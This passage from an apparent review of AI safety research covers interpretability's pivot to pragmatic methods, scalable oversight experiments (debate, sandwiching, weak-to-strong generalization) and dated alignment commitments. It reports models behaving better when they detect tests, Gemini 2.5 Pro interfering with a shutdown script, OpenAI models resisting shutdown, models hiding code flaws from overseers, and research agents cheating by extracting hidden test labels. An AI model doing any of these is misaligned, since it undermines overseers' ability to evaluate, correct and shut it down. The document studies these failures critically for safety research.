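SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. One group studying why models make things up came across features that were active when the model knew facts about a person or place, and others that were active when it didn't. Changing these features could make the model invent answers about things it didn't know, or refuse easy questions about things it knew. SAEs also helped teams find a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December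 2025, Nanda said that SAEs are good for coming up with hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows the concept.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one.

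Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. They took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and recorded the model's activations on each. The difference between the two gave them a steering vector:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

Researchers subtracted a multiple of the vector v from the model's activations during the misalignment tests, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind says the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

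This was useful work on a real model shortly before its release. Without it, Anthropic might have read the 0% as good news. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but the DeepMind team thinks this is hard to keep doing as models get better at spotting artificial text.

The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, so subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened but call it an important possibility to check. Lindsey also told them that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more, so his team had to experiment further. If researchers keep trying vectors until the misbehaviour appears, some of the increase may come from the search itself. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this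 danger and say that the search should optimize only for suppressing awareness, not for changing the misalignment rate. A stronger test would fix the vector first, then apply it to misalignment tests that nobody had used to choose it.

The result also does not belong to the original programme. Lindsey's team did not need to explain the circuits that recognize tests. The DeepMind post calls the project "not mech interp", and Nanda said in his talk that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been no use for it. The 2024 review would class the method as representation engineering. Pragmatic researchers can count the result as a success, but it provides little evidence about whether the 2020 or 2022 goal was achievable.

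### The pivot

The DeepMind post gives three main reasons for changing course. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing tests and cheating on tasks. Ambitious interpretability work had made disappointing progress, both within the team and elsewhere. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the large models and long chains of reasoning that now mattered most.

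The post also lists technical obstacles to complete reverse engineering. SAE errors showed no sign of going away, and larger SAEs kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

In place of the old goal, the team wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and the proxy task measures progress toward it on current models. One North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and its proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, as it did when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that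 would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it clearly that shutdown took priority. It then always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after that instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

The team is unusually frank in the post. It admits to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work and says that its new programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability. It answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it is giving up, then agrees that in a strict technical sense it has given up on complete reverse engineering. It does not claim that the old goal is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. Nanda had already told Wiblin much the same in July, and Wiblin summarised the most ambitious vision as "probably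 dead".

DeepMind's team clearly declared a change of goal and gave the right kind of reason for it. It argued that the next researcher to join the field would do more good working on the new goal than on the old one. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the old goal is unreachable, which the team didn't show. But other people set the 2020 and 2022 goals, so the team's announcement doesn't retire those goals for them.

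The post pays too little attention to the fact that the new programme doesn't replace enumerative safety, which was meant to provide assurance about everything a model might do. Wiblin suggests in his summary of the interview that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, as long as they also use other methods. That would catch about 81% of the occasions when a concept is in use, which may be very helpful for monitoring. But it falls short of the assurance described in 2022, and people who had planned on that assurance need to know that this team won't provide it.

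### Choosing the test afterwards

The post allows two kinds of project. In a focused project, researchers pick the proxy task at the start. In an exploratory one, they follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. The post says it is fine to fit the task to the insight.

This rule can lead researchers to fool themselves, though the team says its purpose is to prevent that. Suppose an insight is worthless, but each possible task has a 5% chance of seeming to confirm it. A researcher who tries 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Readers who see only the successful task will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

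The team does have some safeguards. It asks researchers to state the confirming result in terms of what the model does, because it is too easy to be satisfied with a claim about features alone. They should drop a project if they can't find a suitable task after a real effort, and extend the time limit at most once. The post also defends the work on known and unknown people and places with a better argument. A vector that makes a model refuse questions proves little by itself, because there are many ways to cause refusals. But the researchers found those features through a search that made no reference to refusal, so their effect on refusals was more surprising. This is close to Zahar's condition that a success counts for more if the method wasn't built to produce it.

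Exploration needs some freedom, and Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking results but not much help in finding them. A researcher could still explore freely, report how many tasks they tried, and then name one more task before running it. The post neither discourages nor requires this.

The same record should cover changes to the North Star. The post gives good advice in telling researchers to replace a proxy task that has stopped tracking the larger goal, but one of its examples treats both the task and the larger goal as tentative. If a team can revise both after seeing results, it can call almost any interesting finding a success unless it keeps the earlier versions.

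### Replies to the pivot

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao defended the old goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. He compared understanding a network to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step so that the programmer doesn't have to guess from scattered clues. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because AGI will probably look very different from present models.

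Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. He conceded that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The strongest versions are therefore a poor guide to month-to-month progress, but they do show how far away the goal is. Gao deserves credit for publishing that result in an essay that argues for continuing the work.

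Gao's best evidence was a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Their circuit included over two dozen attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao's group could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but had done so only in new models that it trained to have very few connections. He thought they could probably extend the method to existing models.

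A commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable because the system absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Letting people look up details one question at a time doesn't help, since they would still have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The commenter also asked why the ambitious camp's work shouldn't be called pragmatic if it settles for explanations that are merely more reliable than other methods. Gao had admitted that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has a watertight definition of it. Ambitious researchers will need to define full understanding before anyone can hold them to that goal.

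*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published the same month, took a position between the two. It supported the pragmatists' view that researchers need to ground their work in real behaviour and data, but argued that each side had missed something.

Reactions to DeepMind's openness were warmer. One longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for the post and said that "most people pivot quietly." The skeptic also thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and pointed to criticisms published well before the pivot.

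The longest argument in the comments on the Google DeepMind post was about the safety field as a whole. One commenter complained that much of the field's work didn't even aim at a solution to misalignment. In the commenter's view, people were producing frightening demonstrations and policy proposals, and the field risked raising a generation that had given up on fundamental understanding without knowing what it was missing. The commenter also doubted that scientists can plan breakthroughs by working back from their effects, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to.

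Another commenter replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. On this view, better monitoring could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody ever announces a solution to alignment. The first commenter clarified that they were mainly complaining about work aimed at political results, and that they considered pragmatic interpretability more principled. The two still disagreed about whether engineering without deep understanding reliably makes things better.

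This disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is, which keeping track of the original goals cannot settle. The worry that the field will forget those goals is easier to address. Researchers can pursue marginal gains and still keep a clear statement of the larger goal they have set aside, as DeepMind's team has done.

### Since the pivot

DeepMind has continued to support SAE research. Three weeks after the announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. In 2026 another group cut the cost of checking explanations of safety-related features by 55%. It did this by testing the explanations on whole stretches of text instead of one token at a time.

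Researchers have also continued to work toward full reverse engineering. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. The leading language models have many billions. Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to understand, but researchers who still find networks this small challenging are a long way from explaining a whole frontier model.

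On the pragmatic side, researchers have trained a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. This makes the activations much easier to explore, but the researchers warned that the describing model is itself a black box. It could describe structure that isn't in the activations, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. A safety team that used it to check whether a model's activations represented the idea of being tested might get a fluent but made-up answer. Some critics of the pivot argue more generally that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then have to compete on a task with methods that skip that work. Over time, researchers may keep whichever methods score well, whether or not they explain anything.

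### Scoring the old goal and the new one

Researchers have partly met the scientific goal of 2020. They can explain some circuits in detail, in small networks and in networks they have built to be simple, and their methods can find things in large models that nobody had thought to look for. They cannot break down the behaviour of a whole modern language model into circuits. The 2024 competition to lower reconstruction error was a degenerating problem-shift in Lakatos's sense, since hardly anyone outside the programme needed lower error for its own sake. The researchers involved noticed this within about a year and published the results that showed it.

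The 2022 safety goal has not been met. Nobody can list all the features of a frontier model, or show that the ones related to deception play no part in a given behaviour. Olah deserves credit as a forecaster for warning that the plan might well fail, but his warning doesn't change the result.

Early work toward the new goal is promising. Anthropic used steering to expose a misleading test result on a model it was about to release, a problem that people outside interpretability had good reason to want solved. The result came mostly from simple methods, so it owes more to researchers' skill in working with a model's internals than to any theory of how networks compute. The DeepMind post gives no criterion for failure of the programme as a whole, but the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values results in the next two to five, so an assessor can begin checking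 by the end of 2027.

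## Scalable oversight: from supervising superhuman systems to closing a measured gap

Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside a model, while scalable oversight researchers try to help people judge its outputs. The term "scalable oversight" dates to a 2016 paper about a different problem from the one most researchers now mean by it.

### Costly judgments and impossible ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. One of them, scalable oversight, was the problem of training a system when the best feedback takes too long to give often. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any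 dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug.

In this version of the problem, someone can give the right answer, but it isn't practical for them to give it often. The main proposal was a kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the system sees its reward on only a few of its attempts and has to work out the rest. The paper suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts to see whether the system learned nearly as fast. It also said that people can discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligent machines.

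The office robot's user could give correct feedback with a few more hours, but two papers from 2018 took up problems where extra time might not help at all. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considered tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks and can't take in enough to judge an attempt, except perhaps by waiting years for the results. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) added that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect.

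Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on all three papers, and the later two clearly state that their problem is harder. The distinction between that problem and the 2016 paper's blurred afterwards. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still marked the shift, saying that with artificial general intelligence the issue is no longer one of human effort "but of safety". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives both the cost and the difficulty of evaluation as reasons for the research. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems more intelligent than humans, and cites the 2016 paper for this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise credits the 2016 paper with raising the question of systems that may be more capable than their evaluators.

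This is a mild case of Whig history, and it hides a success. The 2016 paper suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever nobody had provided a reward. Developers of chat assistants now do much the same with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare some pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the assistant to score well with the reward model. RLHF is progress on the 2016 goal, though an assistant can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It does little for the 2018 goal, because the reward model learns from people who can't judge the hard cases.

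### Amplification

Christiano's group proposed building the missing judgments from easier ones. A person, H, answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, X. H breaks a hard question into smaller ones, the copies of X answer those, and H combines the answers. X then trains to produce the combined answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help from X, and X learns to copy those answers. With a slightly better X, H can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the conclusions of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H splits the questions and combines the answers, with no outside score.

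The group tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links. The model learned them almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of solved problems for the other method. But a hand-written program took the place of the person, and the paper says the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments therefore support the training method but don't test the 2018 goal's central assumption that people can split up such tasks.

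### Debate, step by step

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss, and both train by playing it many times.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought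 decisive, not every argument for every destination.

All of this depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says that experiments must settle whether this is true in any given setting.

The mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can settle the class of problems called P. If one AI system proposes a solution for H to check, they can settle NP. With two opponents, Alice wins on question q if

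there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the statements in between. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

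One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many are in the lower and upper halves of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With 30 additions and one test, the judge has in effect checked a count over a billion numbers.

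The argument assumes perfect players, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. Their one experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels chosen by the two debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, and Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if debaters can't reveal false evidence. The experiment is therefore evidence about the 2018 goal when a judge can't look at everything, but not when the judge can see everything and still doesn't understand it.

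### Sandwiching

Such ideas were hard to test on realistic tasks, because if people can't judge the answers, an experimenter can't tell whether the method worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggested choosing a task where a model is better than some people and worse than others. The less capable people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts check the results. Cotra called this "sandwiching", since the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

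Cotra's example was medical advice from the language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a huge amount of medical text but by default imitated a random internet user. The question was whether people without medical training could get it to give the best advice it was capable of. Medical experts had to stay out of the training completely, a condition that one commenter spelled out and Cotra endorsed. Another commenter feared that researchers could otherwise just train the model on expert advice, which would teach them nothing about supervising a system with more knowledge than any expert.

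*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment of this kind. Amodei and Olah were among the co-authors, so two of the people behind the 2016 definition had by then accepted the broader one. The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes, too little to read one properly. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes, but couldn't look anything up elsewhere.

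| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model, using only conversation, did better than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. They learned to trust it on facts but not arithmetic, and to restart the chat and ask again when they suspected a mistake.

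The samples were small. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers dropped one participant from each task for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was fair, because a person who already outperforms the model can't stand in for the less capable group. But the researchers admitted that the exclusions made it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

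Bowman and colleagues said their study departed from Cotra's design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledged removes a major difficulty. The work's long-term aim was for people to supervise a model correctly on the first attempt, without being told afterwards how they had done.

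The participants' calibration is the most informative result for that aim. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Without an answer key, nobody would have known which of these answers were wrong. The experiment showed that an unreliable model can make people more accurate, but not that people can tell when they are accurate enough, which they would need to do when supervising a system that no expert can check.

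### Performance gap recovered

A year later a group at OpenAI replaced the people with a second model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, belonged to the company's Superalignment effort and wanted to know whether a weak supervisor could bring out the full abilities of a much stronger system. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels and called the resulting score its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

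PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the small model labels 70% of the test questions correctly, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct labels and 82% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is then (82 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.6. It would be 0 if the large model just copied the small model's answers, and 1 if it did as well as it does after training on correct labels.

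The student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about the task in earlier training. The labels mostly need to indicate which parts of that learning to use, and the teacher's particular mistakes can be hard to imitate.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 standard language datasets, plain training on weak labels recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% with the largest students. They then added a loss term that encourages the student to be confident in its answers, even when it disagrees with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

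On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Working in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the results. The third task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. It was the task closest to how companies align their assistants, and it had the worst results. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%, though extra training on the conversations themselves raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

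The researchers named two ways their setup might be easier than supervising superhuman models. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiment had no practice at imitating small models. Second, the students had probably seen similar tasks in human writing during their earlier training. Superhuman knowledge might never appear in such text, which could make it harder to draw out. The researchers also disclosed that they had checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets until the end.

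The measure has limits. In the example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one answer in ten wrong, because the ceiling is 90%. If the ceiling were 72% instead, a random change of one percentage point in the student's score would move the PGR by 0.5. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that such labels won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate, so researchers can compute the PGR only for tasks that people can evaluate, where they don't need the method.

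The students in these experiments also had no reason to underperform deliberately. A deceptive model could do well where its supervisor might notice errors and badly elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes later research that raised this concern, calling it "weak-to-strong deception". The PGR would be a poor way to detect it, because if the student in the example deliberately gave one false answer in a thousand, its PGR would fall by only 0.005.

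### Debate on trial

Early experiments with debate were not very encouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to QuALITY questions, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with newer models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds. They could read the story and the judge could not, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also tested "consultancy",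 in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong with equal probability. Human judges then scored 78% and model judges 54%.

The most interesting finding was that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate. This is what the central claim of 2018 predicts, though the opposite result was quite possible.

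However, Khan's group used judges that were about as capable as the debaters and lacked only a story that the debaters could read. This matches a case that Irving and colleagues had discussed, in which the material is too long for a person to read. A superhuman system would also be better at reasoning than its judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of advantage on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the three tasks with a hidden text, it also beat letting the judge answer alone. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, it gave a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would have been debate clearly beating judges who answered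 alone, or matching judges who could read the text, and that they saw neither.

In other experiments, the models chose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. A judge facing a single consultant was equally likely to believe it whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. If developers trained a model on a judge's verdicts, debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce the model's errors.

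These experiments test the 2018 goal more directly than the PGR does, because one side always argues for a falsehood. However, that side is instructed to do so, and its opponent is told to expose it. Neither study trained the debaters by having them play the game, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate judgments only after such training. The studies also did not test what happens if both models aim to mislead the judge rather than beat each other.

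### Better theory and tougher games

The 2018 argument allowed debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one might make a false claim that the honest one would need centuries to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the side with the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

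That left the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps containing at least one error that neither side can find. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first system then has to pick an estimate to dispute, so it can't win just by making the argument hard to follow. They proved that an honest player can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The result directly serves the 2018 goal. It is still unknown how many real questions meet the condition, and whether people and trained models behave like the players in the proof.

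Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and had weaker ones oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, Mafia (where the stronger model had to pass as an innocent player) and Backdoor Code (where it had to hide a flaw in a computer program). They also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each system overseeing a slightly stronger one. According to *Thinking Out Loud*, the chain succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points above the first overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that oversight succeeded most often in debate and that success fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

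The study by Engels and colleagues comes closer than most to covering the missing case of a model that isn't trying to help, because the stronger player works against its overseer. But each game has rules and a known winner. Oversight also succeeded only about half the time in the most favourable game, far below what anyone would accept for a dangerous system.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* then reported that debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training when the answers come from a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human judges with weaker AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. It recorded what each judge believed before the debate, so that people who already knew the answer wouldn't count as successes for the method. Debate improved the people's judgments but not the weaker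 models'. If this holds more widely, experiments that use weak models in place of people, as Kenton's did, may underestimate debate, and a weak model would be an uncertain substitute for a person in weak-to-strong experiments.

People also have trouble judging arguments. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in one-to-one conversations with people. When people were initially unsure, the models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The setup resembles consultancy because there is no opponent, and the results fit Kenton's finding that judges can't tell an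 honest consultant from a mistaken one. This also suggests that the opponent in a debate is essential.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still calls the evidence for debate "primarily theoretical". That understates the experimental evidence from question answering, but it is fair for AI agents doing long, open-ended work.

### AI agents raise the score

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had nearly closed the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong student on one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached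 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by the same score the researchers reported, which exaggerates how well the best method works. Performance on new data is a better test. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the best method's PGR on new data as 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

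The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the range of chance. The announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it had scored 0.78. The method that produced the 0.97 score may therefore still be untested at that scale.

The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In the earlier example, with 1,000 test questions, correcting one answer would raise the PGR by 0.005, enough to reveal that label. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks resistant to cheating,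 but none of them predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

The cheating is at least as relevant to the 2018 goal as the 0.97 result. Capable agents exploited gaps in human supervision, and people caught them by reading what the agents had done. That is encouraging, as is the researchers' remark that understanding the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. But the researchers can count only the tricks they found, and they expect that agents trained purely on results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

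Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later project in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. These are useful targets, but people can only write benchmarks for failures they already know how to recognize, so the project provides little evidence about failures they can't recognize.

### Stepping stone or replacement?

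Cotra offered sandwiching as practice for a later problem, and there is a good case for accepting that description. Cotra stated the change of goal openly and gave reasons for it. Sandwiching experiments can also show publicly that a method fails. If people can't supervise a model that experts understand, they have little hope of supervising one that nobody understands, and it is much better to learn this while experts can still catch the mistakes. Cotra assumed that techniques that had worked in several fields without using the experts' knowledge would have a good chance of still working once models surpassed the experts. This assumption could be wrong, but researchers can gather evidence about it by repeating the experiment with larger gaps between supervisor and model, as Engels and colleagues did.

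Critics worried that a model might behave well in training because it detects that it is being trained, then act against people later. Cotra called the proposal's lack of projects on this problem a weakness, and hoped that researchers would see small-scale cases of such deception first and learn from them.

The argument that closing a measured gap has replaced the original problem starts with changes to the experimental design. An answer key replaced Cotra's experts in 2022, and a small model replaced the human supervisors in 2023. By 2026, AI agents could have their work scored against the answer key on request. Each change made the experiments faster and cheaper, and the researchers openly explained most of them. Anthropic said it chose the 2026 problem partly because it has a single, objective measure of success, but the original problem was hard precisely because it has no such measure.

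The use of the term "scalable oversight" also changed. Burns and colleagues wrote that scalable oversight improves the supervision people give, whereas their own work studied how a model generalizes beyond poor supervision. Anthropic describes the same kind of experiment as a proxy for scalable oversight, and the title of its announcement says it uses language models "to scale scalable oversight". Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both studies. Anthropic was right to include the word "proxy", but a reader could still easily conclude that AI agents had nearly solved the problem of supervising superhuman systems, when they had nearly closed a gap between two small models on one dataset.

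Some people also question whether closing the gap is safety research at all. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists the objection that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work, since any company would like to get the most out of its models. It also lists the counterargument that without scalable oversight nobody could check a superhuman system's code for subtle sabotage, and it labels both arguments dubious. The objection is stronger against the PGR than against debate, because a student gets a high PGR by being accurate, which is what customers pay for, while debate at least requires someone to try to deceive the judge.

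On balance, sandwiching as Cotra described it is a legitimate stepping stone, and the PGR is a reasonable tool, though researchers risk treating it as the goal. Bowman and colleagues said in 2022 that researchers should drop the simplifications as it became clearer which techniques worked. The weak-to-strong experiments dropped one by retraining the stronger model, but they kept the answer key and removed the human participants. A harder version would have non-experts supervise a model that may or may not be trying to sabotage the task, without telling them which. Before any expert looked at the results, the non-experts would have to state how often they expected to be wrong. The score would depend on the accuracy of that estimate, since supervisors will have to rely on this kind of judgment when there are no experts left to ask.

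## Two dated promises: superalignment in four years and reliable detection by 2027

Most of the goals described so far had no deadline, so the people who set them could postpone them indefinitely without breaking a promise. Two AI companies took the risk of setting deadlines. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his company until 2027 to make interpretability a reliable way of finding most of a model's problems. As of December 2026, neither deadline has clearly passed, so people can still agree on what would count as success before they know the result.

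### What OpenAI committed to

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the new Superalignment team, set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale, and use it to work out how to align smarter systems.

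Leike and Sutskever called the four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed. The commitment of compute was firmer, because a company can decide how to use its own chips no matter how hard the research is.

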